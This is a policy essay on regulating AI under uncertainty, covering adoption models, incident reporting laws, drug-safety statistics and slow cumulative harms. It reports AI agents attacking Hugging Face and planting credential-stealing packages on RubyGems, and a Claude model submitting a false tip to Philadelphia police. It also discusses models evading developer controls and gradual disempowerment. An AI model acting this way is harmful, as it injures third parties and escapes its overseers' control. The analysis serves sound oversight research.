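Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In the trial example, it is 40, the difference between a trial that always detects harm and one that never does. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and people can learn by waiting.

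Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to go back. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they think one is. If the initial probability is $p_0$ and a disaster, if there is going to be one, arrives at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the probability after $t$ years without one is:

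$$p(t) = \frac{p_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{1-p_0+p_0 e^{-\lambda t}}$$

In their numerical example, the initial probability is 20% and a disaster takes 20 years on average to occur. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. With the values used in the example, the condition simplifies to:

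$$Q_N-Q_O > p\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

Here $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are yearly output with the new and old technologies, and $g_N$ and $g_O$ are their growth rates. The chance of a disaster this year is $p\lambda$, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector then can't return to the old technology. Damage is $\delta$ times the new technology's output, and $\rho$ is the discount rate. The first term in the brackets is the value of the old output that a trapped sector would lose, and the second is the damage beyond what the new technology produces.

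With damage of one to five times output and a 50% chance of being trapped, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Adoption should also start slowly and speed up later. In the 2.6% case, the formula has only about 3% of sectors using the technology after 20 years.

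These numbers depend heavily on the example. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nobody gains by adopting it at first. After 20 years at 2.6%, it is only about 13% better. The 60-year result also comes from setting growth at 3.8% when the discount rate is 4%. Yearly damage is divided by the small difference between these rates, so future damage counts as 500 times its yearly amount, compared with 71 times in the slower case. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution, and they find that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the possible damage is small.

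Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for regulation depends less on these numbers. Companies will adopt the technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage, and the most harmful uses may come first if they are also the most profitable. A uniform tax slows adoption but can't change its order. They show that a regulator can improve on leaving companies alone if it keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They call this a sandbox, although it is closer to a limited release.

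In this model, people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what changes if people can learn only by using AI. In Gans's two-period model, the more people use a harmful system in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second.

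Suppose AI yields a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful system also does damage of 3, and benefits in the second period count for 90% as much as in the first. Without learning, people should adopt the system only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If using it for one period shows whether it is harmful, and they can then stop, trying it has an expected value of $(1-3p)+0.9(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of harm. This is positive up to about 49%, so systems with a chance of harm between 33% and 49% are worth trying even though their expected value in the first period is negative.

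If nobody can reverse adoption, being able to learn from use leads a planner to adopt the system more moderately. With the same numbers and a 30% chance of harm, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt the system everywhere, while one who could would start at about 59% of full use and wait for the result. At a 35% chance, the planner who couldn't learn would not adopt it at all, while the one who could would start at about 46% to find out whether it is harmful.

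Gans summarises how learning changes early adoption, compared with a world in which nobody learns anything:

| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the damage before learning anything.

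The models differ on speed mainly because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assume for simplicity that learning doesn't require use, and that early use might teach people something. Which assumption fits depends on the harm. Before releasing a model, developers can often test whether it gives expert help with a biological weapon, so waiting for the results makes sense. But they can't learn from a laboratory test how millions of pupils will change their habits when they have an AI tutor. Gans makes a similar point about education and social media, where the effects depend on how people respond.

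Learning by use seems well suited to unidentified harms, because nobody knows what to look for in a laboratory. However, Gans assumes that if everyone uses a harmful system in the first period, the harm will certainly appear before the second. That is a poor assumption for slow harms, which may remain hidden for years while adoption becomes harder to reverse. In such cases, faster adoption causes more damage without providing much more information.

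### Radical optionality

Governments can also prepare to regulate AI before they are ready to decide how. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while spending heavily on the ability to regulate it well later.

The argument rests on four assumptions. AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Governments need years to build the necessary institutions, so they can't wait until the technology arrives to start.

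Winter and Bullock therefore want risk reporting by companies, legal protection for employees who reveal dangers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and much more hiring of technical experts. They also want definitions that an agency can update. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million.

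Most of these measures would cost companies little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would accept a 95% chance that public money spent on a measure was wasted, because the possible gain is so large. This reasoning is reasonable for modest spending on staff and testing, but as a general rule it would justify almost any budget, and it is no help in choosing between measures.

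Critics often object that governments with more power to regulate will use it too soon. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures provide information rather than power, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes that nobody can guarantee the powers won't be abused.

A more serious problem is that the government may be unable to use its options in time. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out a large expansion of emergency powers, because governments could use them to punish opponents or entrench themselves. But they point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. An agency with excellent staff and data could recognise a danger early and still lack the legal power to stop it. They suggest rules that take effect automatically when a set condition occurs. These would help, but legislators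 would have to pass them before the danger appeared, which to some extent means regulating in advance.

Winter and Bullock say that people who want stricter rules should also support their approach. They are right in that more information is useful under almost any policy. But their approach does not replace a safety floor, which protects people while the government is still working out what to do.

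### Reacting to evidence

Prof serious, who wants an observatory instead of early rules, puts more weight on the power to act. The bodies that received the observatory's findings could demand changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Evidence from tests and near misses would let them do so before people were hurt.

Prof serious thinks that early rules, besides burdening new products, tend to protect established companies, because the people who would benefit from a technology that does not yet exist cannot organise to defend it. An ambitious law may also give the public false comfort and draw attention away from smaller problems that are already hurting people. These points do not rule out all precaution, and Prof serious accepts rules against failures that have a credible technical basis.

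The case for reacting to evidence is convincing when people can reverse what they have done, which is also when Gans's model supports faster adoption. Chinese lending shows what can go wrong when they can't. The authorities had evidence in 2015 and wrote rules in 2016, which is quick for a government, but the loans had already been made and no rule could make insolvent borrowers repay them. Similarly, when China passed a law protecting facial data in 2021, companies had already collected huge amounts of it, and people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password.

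A fast reaction can therefore come too late if the technology has spread widely before the first evidence of harm appears. In a 2024 commentary, Gans recommends making the adoption of AI easier to reverse, which would give regulators more time. Regulators could also limit how fast a system spreads. A company might start with 10,000 users and need an outside check for signs of harm before each tenfold increase. It would pass three checks before reaching 10 million users, and a fault discovered at the first check would have affected only 10,000 people. But each step would have to last long enough for harm to appear. If each lasted six months, a harm that took five years to develop would not show up in any of the checks.

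## Monitoring systems in use and reporting incidents

Checks during a gradual release work only if the people who see harm report it. Testers will have missed some failures, and the first person to notice one may be a nurse or a company engineer reading logs. An incident reporting system passes their reports to someone who can act on them. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a safety requirement. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

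Other industries have reported incidents for decades. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 US reporting systems, most of them for medicines, transport or computer security. Drug reporting grew out of disasters. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety. Congress then required evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it made drug companies report harmful reactions after sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now collects reports on anything from broken devices to confusing labels without having to name each danger in advance, which makes reporting attractive for harms that nobody has identified.

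### Who reports, and to whom

Gailmard and colleagues recommend two tiers of incident reporting. AI developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and failures in safety-critical uses. Everyone else could report less serious problems voluntarily. The compulsory list would start short because a long one would overwhelm the agency with minor reports and discourage companies from cooperating. It would grow only as the agency gained experience.

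But the compulsory list can only include harms that somebody has already thought of, so a harm that nobody has identified will often be reported through the voluntary tier. The person reporting it may not know that AI was involved. In the earlier example of the drug shortage, the developer would have seen thousands of normal orders, while pharmacists and wholesalers saw the empty shelves. A useful form would let people describe what happened in their own words before choosing a category.

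*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers what developers of the most advanced models should report, and to whom. Under its proposal, only governments would learn how a company trains its models and where people use them. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive evidence of harms, near misses and dangerous abilities, along with descriptions of safeguards and how they failed. A company could then warn its competitors about a fault without showing them how it built the model.

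The plan shares this information only with developers that contribute, so that companies can't collect warnings without giving any. This is a sensible incentive for routine data but a bad rule for urgent warnings, because an excluded company's customers would stay exposed to the same fault. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, suggests instead that California send confidential alerts to developers whose systems have the same weakness.

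Gailmard and colleagues want AI incident reports to go through existing agencies where possible, such as the FDA for medical devices and the aviation authorities for aircraft. This uses experts the government already employs. But *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's reports on about 950 devices that use AI and found the current system insufficient for judging their safety. Separate agencies can also miss a shared cause. If one model misplaces decimal points in a hospital, a bank and a car factory, three agencies may each receive a single odd report. Gailmard and colleagues suggest cross-references between agencies, which will help only if every report names the underlying model and its version.

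### What counts as an incident

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices in designing a reporting system. One is how far a risk must have turned into harm before anyone has to report it. Current AI laws mostly require reports only after serious harm, so they don't cover near misses.

Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and a companion piece on California examine the European rules alongside California's SB 53, which recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it causes death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a foreign state's theft of a leading model if it caused neither. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it reaches the law's high threshold for casualties or damage. A model's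 deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which no developer can judge with confidence.

The EU's AI Act requires the providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
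- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for finished products, before they added rules on general-purpose models, and it fits the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 badly. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved and some 700 of them attacked the site, but they damaged nothing physical, and "property" in the Act appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident to the EU's AI Office, but it did so anyway. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, though neither is binding. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository,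 with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details.

It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, because it mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The Act applied more clearly to the incident only because it also involved agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, during the incident.

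Reports of near misses are useful because near misses are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. Suppose one in 50 events of a certain kind causes an injury. A regulator that hears only about injuries will typically learn of the problem after about 50 events, when it could have known after the first. In the pharmacy example, the assistants might have over-ordered a cheap hay fever pill a month earlier and left wholesalers with two days' stock, and none of these laws would have required anyone to report it.

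The institute recommends that California require reports of observable events, whether or not they cause harm. Its list includes unauthorised access to an unreleased model, a model getting around its developer's controls, and a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own. Developers would also report near misses and anything else they considered important for public safety, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could add new categories without waiting for legislators. This would be a large improvement, since a developer can establish whether a model got around a control far more easily than whether the risk of catastrophe has "materially increased". However, the list covers only events that somebody has already thought of, and the catch-all requirement depends on the developer's opinion.

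The FDA classifies drug reactions by severity and by whether anyone has documented them before, and drug companies must report serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. An AI law could likewise require a report on any harmful event or near miss that the developer's published list of risks does not cover. Some companies would respond by writing vaguer lists, so the regulator would have to insist on specific ones.

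### Deadlines and audits

The new rules differ in how quickly companies must report incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the single 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act with the Californian and European deadlines, which depend on how serious the incident is.

| Rule | Duty | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Report serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | In use since 2025 |
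| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit | Every year | 2028 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | Signed September 2026 |

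The AI Act also gives providers of high-risk systems 2 to 15 days to report incidents, but these deadlines will have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly described the limit as 15 days from the incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the 15 days run from discovery. That is fairer, since nobody can report what they haven't noticed, but it lets a company avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents. The Institute for Law & AI would therefore also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them.

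A company that has to report an incident within 72 hours will rarely know the cause by then, so the EU Code asks for a first report, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Under SB 53, a developer only has to describe the incident briefly, say when it happened and why the law covers it, and state whether the company was using the model internally. It can choose whether to send a fuller report later. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that the law is mainly meant to produce evidence for future policy, and they want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Large developers do send California quarterly summaries of risks from internal use (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*), but each company decides which assessments to carry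 out.

Auditors can check whether a company reported what it should have. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The White House accord relies on promises from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to hire auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

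California may go further, but its proposed changes are still only recommendations. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) directed officials to consider placing independent verifiers inside developers' laboratories and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting and mandatory outside checks during training, development and use.

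An auditor can estimate how many incidents a company has missed by searching for them independently. Suppose the company has found 90 incidents in its logs and the auditor finds 50, of which 30 are also on the company's list. The company has then found 60% of the auditor's incidents. If it also found 60% of all incidents, there were 150 in total, and both searches missed 40. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for everyone to spot, which is likely for new kinds of failure and almost certain if both searches use the same AI model to read the logs.

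### The false tip in Philadelphia

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for information about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a false tip through its form. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) adds that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives.

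Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the event "unacceptable".

The tip did no known damage, but a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. California's definition would not have covered it, because nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. A 72-hour deadline that started only when Anthropic noticed would not have helped much either.

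Anthropic had a record of what its model did but had not recognised the problem. The police had the tip, but it was in their spam folder, where they had no reason to look. Even a detective who read it might have blamed a human prankster. If companies made their agents identify themselves when filling in forms, people who receive false or strange messages could at least complain to the right company.

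### Getting people to report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of landing instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, passes on urgent hazards and publishes the anonymous accounts. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

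The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many from people describing their own mistakes. Gailmard and colleagues credit it with significantly improving aviation's safety culture. Nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft, training and collision warnings improved over the same decades. But it shows that professionals will report near misses in large numbers if they trust the people who read the reports.

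AI companies risk more by reporting incidents than pilots do. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues point to the loss of trade secrets, damage to reputation, lawsuits, and the chance that competitors will stay silent. A duty to disclose test results could also discourage companies from testing thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that report and penalties for false or careless reports. They would also hide a company's identity from other developers, but not from the government. They admit that competitors may still guess it from the details.

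Aviation's practice of protecting people who report faults only partly suits AI. A pilot has a personal interest in preventing the next crash, but a company that reports a fault bears the consequences while its rivals share the benefit. Confidential reporting therefore suits individual engineers better than their employers, which should be required to report. Any protection for companies should stop courts from treating a report as an admission, but it should not excuse the harm the report describes. The EU Code already takes roughly this approach.

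Even good reporting systems miss most events. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of drug safety and found that a median of 94% of harmful reactions went unreported. At that rate, 20 reports would imply more than 300 cases. Harm from AI may be reported even less often, because doctors know that drugs have side effects, while a person harmed by an AI system may not know that it was involved.

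Secrecy can encourage companies to report, but it also prevents outsiders from finding what the agency has overlooked. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain SB 53 incident reports through records requests, and that even legislators may see only redacted versions. The public gets an annual summary. By contrast, the FDA publishes its database of drug reactions, and researchers have searched it for side effects and dangerous combinations of drugs. Publishing anonymous accounts, as NASA does, would be a reasonable compromise for AI, with technical details removed where they would help an attacker.

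Too many reports can be as bad as too few. If people use a chatbot 5 million times a day and complain about one use in 10,000, the agency receives 500 reports a day. Ten analysts who each read 20 a day can read 200, so about 110,000 are left unread after a year. Software can group duplicates and put the severe cases first, but it is likely to rank an unfamiliar harm as unimportant, much as Philadelphia's filter treated the tip as spam. Analysts should therefore read a random sample of the reports that the software puts last, too.

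### Testing for a pattern

Drug regulators look for patterns by comparing the reports on one product with the reports on others. Suppose a regulator has 500 reports on one voice assistant, and 20 of them mention dizziness, which nobody expected a voice assistant to cause. Of the 10,000 reports on all other voice assistants, 50 mention dizziness. The *proportional reporting ratio* compares the two shares:

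$$\frac{20/500}{50/10{,}000} = \frac{4\%}{0.5\%} = 8$$

If this assistant were like the others, the regulator would expect only 2.5 reports of dizziness. It received 20, which is eight times as many. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 4.8 to 13, so chance is a poor explanation. In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis proposed flagging a drug for review when there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the numbers depart from chance, is at least 4. The dizziness reports meet all three conditions, with a chi-squared statistic above 80.

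The ratio does not show how often the assistant makes people dizzy, because it does not account for how often people use it. Suppose people used this assistant 10 million times and all the others combined 10 million times. There would then be 2 reports of dizziness per million uses for this assistant and 5 per million for the others. The ratio is 8 only because this assistant's users report so few other problems. Gailmard and colleagues therefore want regulators to have usage figures as well as reports.

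The ratio also does not show that the assistant caused the dizziness. A news story could have prompted its users to report symptoms they would otherwise have ignored, or the assistant could be popular with older people, who get dizzy more often.

A low ratio does not prove that a product is safe either. If the same assistant attracted another 4,500 complaints about billing, the share of its reports that mention dizziness would fall from 4% to 0.4% and the ratio from 8 to 0.8, although just as many people had become dizzy. If every assistant used the same faulty voice software, they would all have a similar share and the ratio would be close to 1. Shared faults are a serious problem for AI because so many products depend on a few models. Regulators should therefore compare products by their underlying model, and compare this year's reports with last year's.

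The test also produces false alarms. A regulator that checks 200 products for 500 effects makes 100,000 comparisons, and if chance alone triggers one in a thousand, it will have 100 false signals to investigate. The regulator can also test only for effects that have a name, so somebody first has to read the reports and notice, for example, that several people felt dizzy. The Good–Turing estimate can suggest how often new types are still appearing, but not what they are.

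### From a pattern to a decision

To check whether a signal is real, an investigator would remove duplicate reports, contact some of the users and ask the developer for logs. If all 20 cases of dizziness followed an update to the assistant's voice, and new reports stopped when the developer reversed it, the update would be the likely cause. Outside researchers can help. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a partnership between American academics and regulators that began in 1998 and found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed. Another American programme, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, uses the medical records of a known population, so its researchers can calculate how often a reaction follows a vaccine. An AI regulator could calculate such rates only if developers had to supply usage data.

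Once an incident is reported, somebody has to act on the report. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues list possible government responses, such as consulting experts, questioning the developer, ordering more tests or recommending new standards. SB 53 does not let California's Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that the office be able to compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts and publish its findings. It also recommends that developers preserve evidence for five years.

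An agency with these powers may still do nothing, so the law should also include a *trigger*, an observation specified in advance that obliges someone to act. For example, when a signal meets the three drug-safety criteria, a named official might have 30 days either to open an investigation or to record why they did not.

American car regulators had reports of problems and the power to act on them when drivers began dying in General Motors cars with a faulty ignition switch, which could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. In 2007 an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration recommended an investigation, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes in which airbags had not opened. A panel at the agency saw no trend in the data and decided against it. The agency's investigators had overlooked a Wisconsin police report in its 2007 files that linked the switch to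 the airbags. GM did not begin recalling the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

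## Detecting harms that build up slowly

*Cumulative harm*, which builds up in small steps, may produce no reports, unlike General Motors' faulty ignition switch, which caused crashes that people could report. To detect cumulative harm, a regulator has to choose something people care about, such as children's reading or young people's chances of finding a first job, and measure it for years.

### Why incident reports miss cumulative harm

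Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, faced a small version of this problem soon after ChatGPT appeared. Users were posting the chatbot's answers, which looked reliable but were often wrong. A single wrong answer on a forum is common, and no reporting rule would cover it, but people could produce these answers far faster than anyone could check them. Kolt recounts in a law article on large-scale harm from AI that the forum banned all answers from the chatbot.

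Stack Overflow could see all the answers in one place and could ban the AI-generated ones, but most cumulative harms are spread over many firms, each of which sees only its own small part. Kolt also argues that AI developers have little reason to prevent harm spread across society because they don't bear the consequences. For the same reason, they have little incentive to measure it.

People also get used to each new level of harm. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome": each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so nobody registered the full decline. A teacher who starts work this year has never taught a class without chatbots, so if pupils used to write better, the teacher may not notice.

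By the time a slow harm is large enough to see, many other things have changed too, so people can argue about the cause. Regulation may also make the harm harder to detect. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns that rules for one use of AI can push the harm into areas that nobody monitors, so the figures for the regulated use improve while the total harm stays the same.

### Accumulating risk and gradual disempowerment

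Some researchers think that slow harms from AI could end in catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the usual picture, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, attackers use household devices to bring down power grids, surveillance discourages people from speaking freely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

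Kasirzadeh's account allows for partial recoveries, but its main weakness is the assumption that damage outpaces them. Suppose a country's capacity to absorb shocks starts at 100 and each disruption removes 5. If the country regains 4 before the next disruption, 50 disruptions will halve its capacity. If it regains all 5, the damage never accumulates. The account also does not specify where the critical thresholds lie.

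A regulator could look for harms that build up slowly by measuring how long systems take to recover from disruptions. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described how ecosystems and other complex systems often recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If hospitals took longer each year to return to normal after a computer failure, that would be a warning even if nobody knew where the threshold was. However, some systems collapse without this warning.

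Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence without a final shock, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. Each replacement may be sensible for whoever makes it, since a firm that keeps expensive staff can lose its customers to one that doesn't. The effects also reinforce each other. For example, a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages depends less on its voters and more on those companies.

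Critics object that if AI systems do what people ask, people can use them to notice their own loss of influence and stop it. Voters would still have their votes, and shareholders would still own the companies. But many people own no shares, and noticing the trend isn't enough to stop it when anyone who holds back alone falls behind competitors. Oil-producing countries offer a partial precedent. Some governments that live on oil revenue pay little attention to their citizens, but Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The objection is therefore strongest if people act while institutions still depend on them. A government could track that dependence through the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages.

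### Baselines, indicators and comparison groups

Monitoring for slow harms has to start before people use a technology widely, because nobody can later record what things were like without it. Four Polish medical centres happened to have such a record when they introduced AI that helps doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. Doctors may have lost some skill by relying on the tool. No reporting system for AI incidents would have picked up this decline, because the AI wasn't in use when doctors missed the growths.

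These figures don't prove that AI caused the decline, since the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. A health service could learn more by introducing the tool in half its clinics, chosen at random, a year before the others. The clinics that wait would be a comparison group, though their patients would get any benefits a year late. A regulator has to arrange this early, because there is no comparison group once everyone uses the technology.

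The best indicators of harms that nobody has identified measure outcomes people value, whatever might affect them. A school system could track how well pupils write without help, how long they can concentrate and how well they sleep. Tracking these outcomes doesn't require a theory of what AI might do to children, but each one costs money to track.

The regulator also has to assess many systems together. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, a qualified person who applies to all ten has a one-in-ten-billion chance of being rejected by every employer. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor who checks each employer separately won't detect the difference.

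Finally, the regulator should set triggers before anyone knows whose interests they will hurt. Kasirzadeh suggests updating thresholds regularly to reflect changes in technology and society. That keeps them relevant, but it can turn a shifting baseline into official policy. A regulator could avoid this by always publishing the original baseline next to the current one.

### The cumulative-sum test

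A trigger for slow harm has to respond to small, lasting changes without going off after every bad month. Suppose a health service counts a certain type of missed diagnosis. The monthly count averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and then the average rises permanently to 105.

The simplest rule raises an alarm when any month's count reaches 130. If nothing has changed, this causes a false alarm about once in 740 months. But a count of 130 is still rare after the rise, so the alarm takes an average of about 161 months, or more than 13 years, to go off.

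The *cumulative-sum test*, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses instead of judging each month separately:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 102.5)$$

Here $x_t$ is the count in month $t$, and $S_t$ is the running total, which starts at zero. The value 102.5 is halfway between the old average and the new one. If the first four counts are 108, 97, 111 and 104, the running totals are 5.5, 0, 8.5 and 10. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 80.

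While the monthly count averages 100, the total tends to fall back towards zero. Once the average rises to 105, the total climbs by about 2.5 a month and triggers the alarm after about 29 months on average. By then, the rise has caused about 145 extra missed diagnoses, compared with about 805 under the single-month rule. False alarms are still about 740 months apart on average.

These figures assume that the monthly counts are independent and normally distributed, and that the regulator knows the true average and standard deviation. Real counts often vary with the season or stay high for several months in a row, which makes false alarms more frequent. If the number of patients is growing, the regulator should use a rate per patient instead of a count.

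The test is also very sensitive to errors in the baseline. A 24-month average has a standard error of about 2. The table shows what happens if the regulator recorded an average of 100 but the true average was slightly different.

| True average before the rise | Average after the rise | Months between false alarms | Months to detect the rise |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 98 | 103 | about 9,400 | about 63 |
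| 100 | 105 | about 740 | about 29 |
| 102 | 107 | about 120 | about 18 |

An error of 2% in the baseline can double the time needed to detect a slow rise in harm, or make false alarms six times as frequent. Two years of records from before a technology spreads may not be enough to estimate the baseline accurately.

A regulator who applies the test to 100 separate indicators should expect a false alarm about every seven months, even with perfect baselines. An alarm also only shows that something has changed, so somebody still has to find out why.

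### The missing white-collar jobs

Economists are having that argument about office work in the United States. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published a report on missing white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the report's main figures. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. Incident reports would not record this, because employers don't have to report jobs they didn't advertise.

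The report's subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's website is "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", but its researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject, because its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

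The figure of 1.5 million depends on the baseline. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, for example because more people were retiring, the gap would disappear. The report also finds that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. But that average includes an unusual hiring boom and the years when AI was spreading, so it isn't a clean baseline either.

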